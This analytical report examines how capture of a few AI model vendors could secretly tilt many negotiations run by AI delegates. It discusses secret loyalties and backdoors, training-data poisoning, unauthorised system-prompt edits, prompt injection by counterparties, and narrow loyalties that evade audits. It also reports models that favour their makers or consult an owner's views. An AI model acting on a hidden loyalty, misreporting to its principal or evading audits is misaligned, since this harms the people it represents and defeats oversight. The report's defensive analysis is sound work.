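# Few vendors, many negotiations: guarding AI delegates against correlated capture

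## What an AI delegate is and what it means for its vendor to be captured

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates for a person, firm, community or state, called its principal, and may propose, accept or refuse terms. Most delegates run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to converse and follow instructions. A delegate's vendor is the company that supplies this model or a service that runs on it, and there are few such companies. Delegates from one vendor can therefore take part in thousands of negotiations between parties who have never dealt with one another, and sometimes represent both sides of the same negotiation. Someone who gained hidden influence over that vendor could shift the terms of all these negotiations at once.

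Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, expect people to use AI delegates for the same reasons they hire human agents: the agent's time costs less, the agent is better at the task, or the principal would rather stay out of sight. Unlike an adviser, a delegate can commit its principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal agents that bargain for their users, lists three things a person hands over along with a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle: authority to bind them, private information, and a stake in the outcome. A delegate is also a representative, in the sense Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) use in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. It is supposed to act for one party, as a lawyer does, rather than go between the parties, as a matchmaker does.

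### A small price negotiation

Suppose the seller of a house will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, the figures *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses to measure how language models bargain. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a principal would still accept. It normally depends on what the principal could get elsewhere, since a negotiator should not accept a deal worth less than the best outside alternative, according to the primer in *PieArena* (2026). The $10,000 between the two reservation values is the bargaining range, which negotiation researchers call the zone of possible agreement. Any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no sale. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 235,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 225,000. These gains always add up to $10,000, so every dollar the buyer's delegate gives up goes to the seller.

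Each side can also send a delegate to negotiate for it. In each round of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of negotiating agents, the agent chooses to offer, accept or reject, names a price if it is offering, and writes a message to go with its decision. It knows its own reservation value and has to infer the other side's from the prices and messages it receives. Even with so few moves, a disloyal delegate can open too high, concede too fast, accept too early, or mention in a message that its buyer could go to $235,000.

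Suppose two loyal delegates would have settled at the midpoint, $230,000, but a disloyal buyer's delegate settles at $233,000. If the delegate systematically shifts terms this way, the shift is called its tilt. The extra $3,000 is 1.3 per cent of the price but 60 per cent of the $5,000 the buyer would have gained at the midpoint. The buyer never learns the seller's limit and still pays $2,000 less than their maximum, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

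Keeping the final decision gives the principal only limited protection, because the delegate supplies the information the decision is based on. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent is negotiating how to divide $100, and the other side asks for $43, one dollar more than the user had authorised. The agent reports that the other side has already gone back on two tentative agreements, warns that pushing again risks the deal, and asks what to do. The user tells it to try $42 once more and accept $43 if that fails. This instruction is sensible if the report is accurate. But a disloyal delegate could send the same message about a counterpart who had never gone back on anything, and a user who read only that message would give the same instruction.

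### The layers of a delegate and who controls each

The base model is the bottom layer, produced by the first and largest round of training. Only the company that trained it can alter the original. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish firms that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from firms that customise other companies' models for particular uses, such as Harvey and Sierra. A principal who buys from a customising firm depends on two vendors and may know the name of only one. When the base model changes, the principal might see a new version name but would not see what had changed inside the model, because its parameters are an enormous list of numbers rather than readable text.

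In later training, the vendor trains the base model further on chosen examples and rewards to shape how it follows instructions, what it refuses and, in principle, how hard it bargains. A firm that customises the model may add its own round of training. Training at this stage can also affect how loyal the model is to its principal. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), training models to protect their principal's interests reduced what they leaked to the opponent and improved their results. The paper also explains that loyalty is harder to check than politeness, which one can often judge from the reply alone. To judge loyalty, one has to know whom the model represents and who was entitled to the information. Presumably similar training could make a model less loyal, and the principal would see only ordinary-looking replies. Even the vendor does not see all the effects of its training. OpenAI's *Inside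 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's published rules.

The system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The model's vendor, the firm that built the delegate, and the principal may each write standing instructions for the delegate. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the vendor's instructions override the building firm's, which override the user's. The *Model Spec* also warns that building firms may not know of the vendor's messages, that users may not know of the vendor's or the building firm's messages, and that the model's reasoning before it answers may be hidden from building firms and users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, likewise has the model assume that the user may be unable to see the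 building firm's instructions.

The prompt is the quickest layer to alter because changing it requires no retraining. According to a statement by Elon Musk's company xAI, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change on 14 May 2025 to the prompt that Grok, the company's chatbot, uses on the social network X. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about other things. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Users noticed because the answers were absurd, whereas an instruction to concede an extra three thousand dollars on a house would produce nothing so strange. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on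 purpose, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not a delegate that another firm builds on OpenAI's model.

Software surrounds the model. It includes memory, search, the functions that send an offer or sign a contract, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it replies. The vendor, the firm that builds the delegate and the makers of any connected tools can each change their part. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium, to stop the interface from appearing frozen. This and two other changes led to six weeks of complaints about quality. The model's parameters had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes, so a principal who had tested only the model would have found nothing wrong with it.

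The last component is hosting, the machines on which all this runs. Their operator could in principle substitute another model, alter messages in transit, or record every reservation value that clients type in. The operator may not be the vendor. Anthropic, for example, also offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The principal knows little about the hosting beyond what the contract says. Kapoor and colleagues want agents to run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so that users can see and control what the agent does. That would give the principal control over the hosting, and with it much of the software and the prompt, but the base model would still be as its trainer made it.

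### What counts as capture

Capture is hidden influence over a vendor or its model that makes delegates serve someone other than their principals. The someone else is the hidden beneficiary. It can work through any of the layers above. If someone has deliberately put the disposition into the model itself, the result is a secret loyalty, the subject of Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. (They call the beneficiary the "principal", which is confusing, since in the law of agency the principal is the client.)

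Several other delegate failures can look like capture to the client. An outage is the easiest to rule out. Like capture, it hits all of a vendor's clients at once, and it may even benefit a counterparty favored by a deadline, but clients know within minutes that their delegate has stopped working and can send a person instead.

Honest error is much harder to tell from capture. Anthropic's troubles in the spring of 2026 were honest errors, yet Anthropic wrote afterwards that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the fault. Honest errors also don't always cancel out. A badly trained delegate that concedes too quickly to every seller costs its buyers as much as a captured one would, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, warns that systematic errors multiply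 across transactions just as gains do. Capture differs from honest error because someone chose the shift and wants it to stay, whereas a vendor that learns of an honest error has every reason to repair it. A client can't tell the two apart from prices alone and needs evidence of how the behaviour arose, such as training records or the history of the prompt.

An openly declared commercial preference is not capture either, because it is not hidden, though it may still be a bad bargain for the principal. If the maker of a purchasing delegate announces that the delegate deals only with partner suppliers who pay a commission, the principal can allow for that or go elsewhere. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that disclosure is a weak remedy, because it works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to, and because an agent's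 user may never see the options the agent passed over. That is probably right. The paper concludes that developers and deployers should also owe users a legal duty of loyalty.

Manipulation by the other side during the talks differs from capture because nobody has tampered with the buyer's vendor. The seller's delegate might invent a rival bid, or hide instructions in an attached survey in the hope that the buyer's model will obey them. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the model should treat such text as information and not as a command, but it will sometimes fail to. The harm comes through the messages of that negotiation, where an investigator can later find it. A trick that works on one client's delegate may well work on every delegate with the same model, so the damage can spread widely. Even then, the remedy is a model that is harder to fool, whereas guarding against capture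 requires doubting the vendor.

A case from Genasci Smith and colleagues lies near the border of the definition. A travel-booking agent reserves a more expensive hotel that is affiliated with its maker, and does not tell the traveller about cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Nobody broke in or took a bribe, and the company is only pursuing its own revenue. This is still capture, even if the same label then applies to half of online commerce, because the traveller's delegate served someone else and the traveller had no way of knowing. The hidden beneficiary can be the vendor itself. If the app had disclosed at the moment of booking that it favours hotels that pay it, and that cheaper ones were available, this would have been a declared preference. A line deep in the terms of service saying that the company "may receive commissions" would not be enough, because the traveller could not learn from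 it which way this booking was biased or by how much.

### From one bribed lawyer to every client at once

Bribing a human negotiator does limited damage. A bribed lawyer harms one client and perhaps a few others. To tilt another firm's negotiation, the briber has to find another corruptible person, pay again and risk exposure again. If a company uses a hundred human negotiators in a year and one of them is bribed, it has one bad deal in a hundred.

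Correlated capture is capture that affects many principals' delegates at once because they share a vendor or a component. One changed model can harm every client in the same way on the same day. If the captured delegate from the house sale acted for a thousand buyers, the same $3,000 tilt in each sale would shift $3 million in total, and the hidden beneficiary would need no more effort for the thousandth purchase than for the first. The company with a hundred negotiations would get a bad deal in every one. Choosing a different model from the same vendor may not help. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, it lowered coding quality in three different models until the company removed it four days later. That change was innocent, but a malicious one could have reached all three models in the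 same way.

The same vendor may supply the delegates on both sides of a negotiation. Anthropic's constitution already provides for Claude negotiating for one person against an agent acting for another, and that agent could be a second Claude. There is nothing sinister about this if both delegates are loyal. But if the vendor is captured, the hidden beneficiary may be able to learn both sides' reservation values and pick the winner, and neither delegate will object. In the terms of Kapoor and colleagues, each principal believes they have hired their own representative, but the two have hired a single go-between who works for a third party.

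In everyday commerce the harm consists of many small losses, and the total goes to the hidden beneficiary. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers too minor to be worth a person's time, and nobody will reread those contracts over a one per cent difference. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly observe that private lawsuits will not stop the steering of consumers, because it is invisible to them by design and usually costs each of them little.

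Some negotiations happen only once. Suppose two communities share a valley, disagree about what in it is sacred, and send delegates to settle a charter for the land that will bind their grandchildren. They have no market price to compare the result with, and no large set of similar charters to average. Their reservation values are not single numbers either. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a house seller mostly has to convey a trade-off between price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, so even small errors in conveying the buyer's preferences can propagate. A community's values presumably have more dimensions still, which gives bias more places to enter. Its members could argue for years over whether a clause was a fair concession or a betrayal, and by then the other community would have built on the land.

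## Measuring how many negotiations one vendor touches

A captured vendor can tilt only negotiations in which it supplies at least one delegate. The vendor's exposure is the share of all negotiations that meet this condition. Exposure is usually much larger than market share, because every negotiation has at least two parties and any of them may be the vendor's client.

### From market share to exposure

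Suppose a vendor supplies a share *s* of all delegates, each party uses one vendor, and parties meet at random, so their vendor choices are independent. The probability that a given party uses a different vendor is 1 − *s*. In a two-party negotiation, the probability that both parties do is (1 − *s*)², so the vendor touches a share 1 − (1 − *s*)² of these negotiations and supplies both delegates in a share *s*². With *n* parties, the vendor touches a share 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

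Vendors' shares of spending can serve as a rough stand-in for their shares of delegates. At the end of 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. We assume that twelve small vendors hold one per cent each. The last row of the table instead gives the leader 56 per cent. That is OpenAI's share of large companies' spending in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey by the venture capital firm a16z.

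| Vendor's share | Touches two-party talks | Supplies both sides | Touches five-party talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 16% | 92% |
| 27% | 47% | 7% | 79% |
| 21% | 38% | 4% | 69% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 56% (alternative leader) | 81% | 31% | 98% |

As the leader's share grows from 40 to 56 per cent, the proportion of two-party talks in which it supplies exactly one side hardly changes, from 48 to 49 per cent, while the proportion in which it supplies both nearly doubles. Once a vendor is already large, further growth therefore mainly adds negotiations in which it supplies both sides.

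The problem is worse in talks among many parties. Even the vendor with 21 per cent of the market supplies at least one delegate in most five-party talks. If three votes out of five decide the outcome, a vendor with 40 per cent of the market supplies a majority of the delegates in 32 per cent of such talks, and one with 56 per cent does so in 61 per cent.

The sum of *s*² over all vendors gives the chance that two parties share a vendor, whichever it is. This sum is the concentration index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. With Menlo's shares it is 0.1600 + 0.0729 + 0.0441 + 12 × 0.0001 = 0.278, so two parties share a vendor 28 per cent of the time. A market of 3.6 equally large vendors would give the same figure. The twelve small vendors together add only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it is not reassuring that fifteen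 companies sell delegates. In five-party talks, all the parties have different vendors only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the leading vendor has 56 per cent of the market, the index is a little over 31 per cent when many tiny vendors hold the rest and 51 per cent when a single rival does.

These figures are averages over the whole market, and the odds are different for a principal who knows its own vendor. Suppose a company runs its hundred yearly supplier negotiations on a model from the market leader, which has a 40 per cent share. All hundred are exposed to that vendor, and in about 40 of them the supplier's delegate also comes from it. If the company moves to one of the small vendors, the leader still touches about 40 negotiations, because those suppliers chose it.

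Random matching is the weakest of the assumptions. Firms in one industry often buy the same tools, while a supermarket chain and the farms that supply it may buy very different ones. But part of the result holds however the parties are matched. In two-party talks, a vendor's exposure is 2*s* minus the share of talks in which it supplies both sides, because adding its share of first parties to its share of second parties counts those talks twice. If the 40-per-cent leader's clients dealt only with one another, it would touch 40 per cent of negotiations and supply both sides in all of those. If its clients never dealt with one another, it would touch 80 per cent and supply only one side in each. Suppose instead that it has 70 per cent of corporate buyers and 10 per cent of their suppliers, which also averages 40. It then touches 73 per cent of their negotiations and supplies both sides in 7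 per cent. A principal can bound the exposure using market share alone, but needs to know who deals with whom to work out how much of it is two-sided.

### Brand, model and cloud

The arithmetic depends on how a vendor is defined, and a delegate has several. In a hypothetical market, ten brands of delegate have equal shares. Four run on model A, three on model B, two on model C, and one on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Six brands rent machines from cloud X, three rent from cloud Y, and the brand using the open-weight model runs its own.

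| Layer | Largest supplier's share | Touches two-party talks | Supplies both sides | Two parties share a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 10% | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Model | 40% | 64% | 16% | 30% |
| Cloud | 60% | 84% | 36% | 46% |

Whoever captured model A could reach nearly two thirds of the negotiations, and a corrupt operator at cloud X could reach more than four fifths, yet a buyer who compared only brand names would think the market healthy. Each layer therefore needs its own count, with the largest supplier at that layer in place of *s*.

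Some companies also supply more than one layer. Google, for example, sells its own models and cloud space. If 20 per cent of delegates run on such a company's model, 30 per cent run in its cloud and 10 per cent do both, the company can reach 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 per cent of delegates, and with random matching it touches 64 per cent of two-party talks. Neither the model count nor the cloud count would show this combined reach, or whether two model vendors with different names are independent of one another.

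The hidden layers are common. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed run internal workflows on models that someone else built. Wang and colleagues found that, for most uses, large companies were moving from tools they had built themselves to applications from outside suppliers. They add that such applications can route different tasks to different models, in which case the customer may not know how many model vendors to count.

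### What the surveys counted

The most useful public figures come from the fourth joint AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, published on 26 October 2026. The three largest providers of model APIs, the interfaces through which a firm's software calls a vendor's model, accounted for 54 per cent of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest in cloud and computing accounted for 79 per cent (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the shares were 44 and 73 per cent.

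That may reflect rising concentration, but the two editions had different respondents and asked different questions. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded to the new survey, most of the detail comes from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, and the results describe those firms rather than the sector.

If each provider relationship represented one delegate, at least one of the three largest model vendors would appear in 79 per cent of two-party talks, and at least one of the three largest clouds in 96 per cent. The figure for the largest model vendor alone is very uncertain. The top three together hold 54 per cent of relationships, which could be 18 per cent each or nearly all with one vendor, so the largest could appear in anywhere from 33 to almost 79 per cent of two-party talks. Relationships are also a crude measure, because a bank that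 drafts memos with one vendor's model and negotiates every contract with another's has one relationship with each.

Of the firms that completed the questionnaire, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but most of these agents recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Only 2 per cent of firms had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than one in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, as Lewis Silkin reports. So probably very few of the agents in the survey are AI delegates that can accept or refuse terms.

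It also shows how little these firms could tell about a vendor's model. 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24 per cent for outside systems. Legal 500 adds that 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for outside systems of high importance. A captured vendor would presumably give the same assurances as a loyal one. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents rated critical dependence on third parties a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected it to be one within one to three years.

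The Cambridge survey of April 2026 is broader, covering 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions (352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators). Partner institutions helped circulate the questionnaire, so the respondents are probably not a random sample. Of the financial firms, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent the Chinese company DeepSeek's. Of all respondents, 69 per cent relied on OpenAI, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

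These percentages add up to 183 per cent because a firm may use several vendors, so they can't serve as market shares in the exposure formulas. They do give a rough upper limit on exposure. If two of the surveyed financial firms met at random, the chance that at least one was a client of OpenAI would be 1 − 0.24², or 94 per cent. The real exposure would be lower, since many clients would use OpenAI for other work and use another vendor's model, or no model, to negotiate.

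Measuring share by spending avoids the double counting, but the sources disagree about who leads. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic first with 40 per cent, and a16z puts OpenAI first with about 56. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each firm ranks its own investment first. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the a16z report, disclose their firm's investment at the outset and say that they checked their results against outside data. They surveyed a non-random sample of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and left out startups that sell AI coding tools. Because they find Anthropic ahead in software development, a count of the whole market that omits those startups would probably understate Anthropic's share, which may explain some of the gap with Menlo. A careful reader would do the calculation twice, once with each report's leader, rather than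 try to decide which investor is right.

None of these sources counted negotiations. Provider relationships, users and dollars can all diverge from the number of deals in which a vendor's delegate takes part. Dollars may be the most misleading measure, because writing software consumes a great deal of model output while haggling over a price takes a few short messages. A vendor could lead in spending because of programmers and take part in hardly any negotiations. Among the uses for which Wang and colleagues name a leader, customer support is probably the most similar to negotiation, and OpenAI is strong there. The surveys also covered firms, mostly financial or very large ones, so they provide no data on the households, small suppliers and communities on the other side of many deals.

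A proper measurement would sample concluded negotiations and record the brand, model and cloud behind each party's delegate. It would also record what was at stake, since a vendor favoured by the largest companies could touch a tenth of the negotiations but most of the money. Nobody seems to have published such a sample. A company can do a small version by listing its own negotiations from last year and asking each counterparty what it used, though some will refuse to answer.

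### Whether the market will tip towards one vendor

A buyer who signs a long contract should also consider how vendors' market shares may change. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, warn that markets for AI agents are prone to tipping, which means that an agent's lead helps it grow further. They attribute this to bargaining power rather than access to data, the usual explanation for concentration in AI. When many shoppers let one agent buy for them, the agent can threaten to take all their business elsewhere, so retailers offer it better terms. These terms attract more shoppers, which makes the threat stronger.

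The shoppers needn't want the same goods. An agent that buys flashlights for some clients and tomatoes for others can use their combined purchases as leverage against a retailer that sells both, such as Target. Agranat and Gal suggest that Target might yield to an agent with only 25 per cent of its buyers, well below the share usually needed for a dominant position under competition law. Agents that sell for many clients could pool them in the same way. Agranat and Gal also expect new users to join agents that are already well connected, a tendency known in network science as preferential attachment, and existing users to switch to those agents for the same reason.

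If they are right, exposure will get much worse. A vendor with 80 per cent of the market would touch 96 per cent of two-party talks and supply both sides in 64 per cent. Leaving that vendor would also cost a client money, because the client would lose the better terms that the vendor's size secures.

The argument is theoretical and has several weaknesses. First, the mechanism needs a single agent that bargains for all its users as a bloc, and a company that rents out its model to fifty competing brands doesn't do this. The brands could tip towards one winner while the market for models stayed divided, and the winning brand might use several models.

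The leverage should also shrink as the leading vendor grows and more sellers become its clients. An agent can threaten a seller with the loss of its clients' business, but when the seller is also a client, better terms for the buyer come at the seller's expense, and one of them has a reason to leave the vendor. Rules against serving both sides might also stop the agent from handling the negotiation. Agranat and Gal mostly consider buyers' agents facing a retailer that has no agent, which is where their mechanism works best.

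Preferential attachment alone does not produce a monopoly either. If there is a fixed set of vendors and each new client picks one with a probability equal to its current share, early luck matters a great deal, but the shares eventually settle, and typically several vendors keep a lasting portion. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. For one vendor to take everything, its attraction has to grow faster than its share. An agent with half the buyers would have to get terms more than twice as attractive as one with a quarter. Agranat and Gal's own example of Target makes such growth look doubtful, since an agent that can already get the terms it wants with 25 per cent of the buyers has less to gain from another 25 per cent.

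The limited data show little tipping among models so far. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of large companies were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Anthropic and Google were taking share from OpenAI, and different vendors led in different tasks. But 65 per cent of the companies preferred to buy from established suppliers when possible, and switching was becoming more expensive. A company may also test three models and then run every negotiation on one. Tipping remains a real possibility among delegate brands, but in the near term the model market looks more likely to have a few large vendors with shifting shares than a single winner.

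### Who can see the whole market

To count the negotiations one vendor touches, someone has to collect the same information from many firms. A principal knows only its own contracts, and a vendor knows its own clients but often not which vendors their counterparties use. Few authorities collect this information. Global News reported that only 24 per cent of those in the Cambridge survey collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years.

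The United Kingdom has gone further than most in regulating critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier on which the financial system depends, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the services concerned. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. According to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Treasury had found that more than 65 per cent of UK organisations relied on these four for their infrastructure. The Paypers reported that in November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which serve areas such as investment management and payments.

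Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop models, but the oversight applies only to particular services that the authorities consider systemic, and would reach a model only if they counted access to it as one of those services. The regime is also meant to prevent widespread disruption, which a captured model would not cause if it kept answering promptly. But it does give the authorities a formal relationship with the largest cloud providers, who could in principle tell them how many financial firms run delegates on their services.

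The Bank and the FCA also convene an AI Consortium of banks, technology companies and researchers. Members of a working group that studied concentration surveyed their professional contacts and concluded that concentration comes from the nature of AI provision, especially at the model and computing layers, where firms have few alternatives. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which cover the June meeting, add that firms relied more on externally hosted models than on self-hosted ones, which may make suppliers harder to replace. A survey of contacts is weak evidence for market shares, and the members speak only for themselves. The Consortium promised a final publication later in 2026.

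Another of its groups warned of sudden outages and also of correlated errors that build up gradually across many firms and may show only when someone compares the firms. Capture that tilted negotiations by one per cent would be hidden in the same way. Each firm would see slightly disappointing prices, and only an authority with data from many firms could notice that those affected shared a vendor.

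The FCA's plans might eventually supply such data. The regulator intends to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, which would help once somebody has noticed a problem. According to Legal 500, it also wants a framework covering the identity and authority of agents that act on customers' behalf. If an agent's registered identity included its model and host, the FCA could count exposure from actual transactions, at least within finance.

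## How a vendor could be captured and why a tilt could go unnoticed

To tilt a negotiation, someone needs access to one of the delegate's layers, from the base model to the hosting. Five kinds of people might try, and they can't all reach the same layers.

| Who | Layers within reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An executive of the vendor | Every layer the vendor runs | Staff who carry out the change may object or talk |
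| An insider, such as an engineer | The layers their job covers, often the prompt or later training | Review by colleagues, and records of who changed what |
| A paying counterparty | None directly, only those of whoever takes the money | The person they approach may report them |
| An intruder | Whatever stolen passwords open, and the base model through public text that vendors train on | The vendor's security, and no say in later changes |
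| A supplier | The component it provides, such as training data, a connected tool or the machines | Little control over the other layers |

### Executives, engineers and outsiders

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with models, lists states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents with harmful aims of their own as the likely attackers. Writing alone, Banerjee worries most about company leaders and about states that have placed people inside the companies. Senior executives can access the training systems directly, get around security rules, and request unusual changes with little explanation.

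Engineers normally need colleagues to approve a change, but whoever added Grok's "white genocide" instruction in May 2025 bypassed that review. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of how models discuss the companies that made them, mentions another change to Grok's prompt that year. According to xAI's head of engineering, the new instruction was to refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

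Outsiders can influence a base model without breaking in, because vendors train on public text. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tampering with training data the main danger. They describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator gave users a way around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model by putting text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train it. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. But both cases involve fairly simple behaviours. It is presumably much harder to use scattered documents to teach a model to bargain well for its clients except when one particular firm is on the other side. Outsiders also can't control the training that comes afterwards, so an insider seems more likely to be responsible for a negotiating tilt.

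The paying counterparty matters most to a negotiator and is the least documented of the five. Banerjee and Aarne don't list it, and no case seems to be public. But a manufacturer that sells to a thousand clients of the same vendor would have a clear motive to pay an engineer, or the vendor itself, to make those clients' delegates concede a little more, because it would gain on every sale.

A supplier can cause harm without the vendor knowing. If someone captures a base model, every firm that customises it passes the fault on to its clients, and the firm's staff can assure those clients in good faith that nothing is wrong.

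### Narrow and broad loyalties

A captured delegate may misbehave in only some negotiations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* places secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty takes effect. At the narrow end, a single cue chosen by the attacker triggers it, and at the broad end, the model examines every situation for a chance to help its hidden beneficiary. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses its actions, from a single prescribed act to anything it judges useful.

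Suppose the hidden beneficiary is a developer who sells houses, and the captured delegates represent buyers. If the loyalty has a narrow trigger and a fixed action, a delegate might accept the developer's second offer whenever the developer's name appears. If the trigger is the same but the delegate has more freedom to act, it might concede quickly in one sale and reveal the buyer's limit in another. If the trigger is broad but the action is fixed, the delegate might make too high an opening offer in every purchase, which would help all sellers and so appeal only to someone who sells a great deal. If both are broad, the delegate would work out for itself who owned the seller's company, whether the buyer was likely to check, and how much it could give away without being caught.

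A negotiating tilt would probably lie towards the narrow end of the activation scale, because the delegate has to favour a particular party and leave other deals alone. It would lie nearer the middle of the action scale, because haggling in words requires some judgement but involves few useful moves. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker across many kinds of situation. A tilt requires much less than that, since a model that can bargain hard can presumably also ease off slightly.

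Narrow activation helps the attacker hide, because a tester who never mentions the developer sees the delegate behave loyally. In the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors testing from outside remained poor at detecting the loyalty even when they knew whom the model served. A narrow loyalty earns less than a broader one would, because it affects only the beneficiary's own deals, but broader activation would leave more evidence.

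Kwon and colleagues give one example from a model in public use. In July 2025, Grok 4 systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, who owns the company that made it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. On the two scales, the activation was fairly broad, since a whole class of topics set the behaviour off, and the action was narrow, since Grok looked up what Musk had said. People could discover the behaviour because they could see Grok's searches. xAI called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, nobody planted it, so it was neither a secret loyalty nor capture. But a buyer would still want to know if their delegate consulted the opinions of its vendor's owner before making an offer.

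Finke and Casper found a less visible leaning in several current models. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 ways. Some questions asked for context, and others asked whether the user should change their dealings with the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than expected from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. On a scale where 1 means complete favour for the maker and none for anyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

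They collected more than 700 answers from each model, and argue that users could not detect the bias in normal use. It is also unclear where the bias came from. A company might have intended it or caused it accidentally by training on its employees' writing, or the model might have come to protect its maker's reputation without anyone teaching it to. At the four companies whose models showed the bias, the newest models were the least biased. The newer models may have improved, or they may be better at recognising a test.

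Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering, since standard evaluations should find it fairly easily. The bias towards makers is of a different kind, and finding it took a study designed for the purpose. A bias towards a particular steel supplier would be even harder to find, because few researchers would think to look for it.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

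Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful aims that arise in a model without anyone planting them. His best argument is that a secret loyalty has to serve somebody, and defenders can list the candidates. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials of several states and the heads of AI companies. Including all insiders with access to training adds between 500 and 2,000 more.

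That list is far too short for commercial negotiations. Any firm that could afford a bribe might be the hidden beneficiary, so a vendor would have to consider many thousands. A single principal has fewer to check. A company with a hundred suppliers can test whether its delegate treats any of them differently, and do the same for the vendor and its main owners. Two communities negotiating over a valley have even fewer names to test. Subsidiaries and middlemen could still conceal a beneficiary, and every test takes work, but a single principal keeps most of this advantage.

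Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. An engineer caught planting a loyalty can lose their job and face prosecution, and other companies will not hire them, whereas misalignment may return the next time a company trains a model. He concedes that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or shut out. It is also weaker against a paying counterparty. A supplier that got good prices can say it bargained well, and unless someone finds the payment or the instruction behind the tilt, it can keep the money and its reputation.

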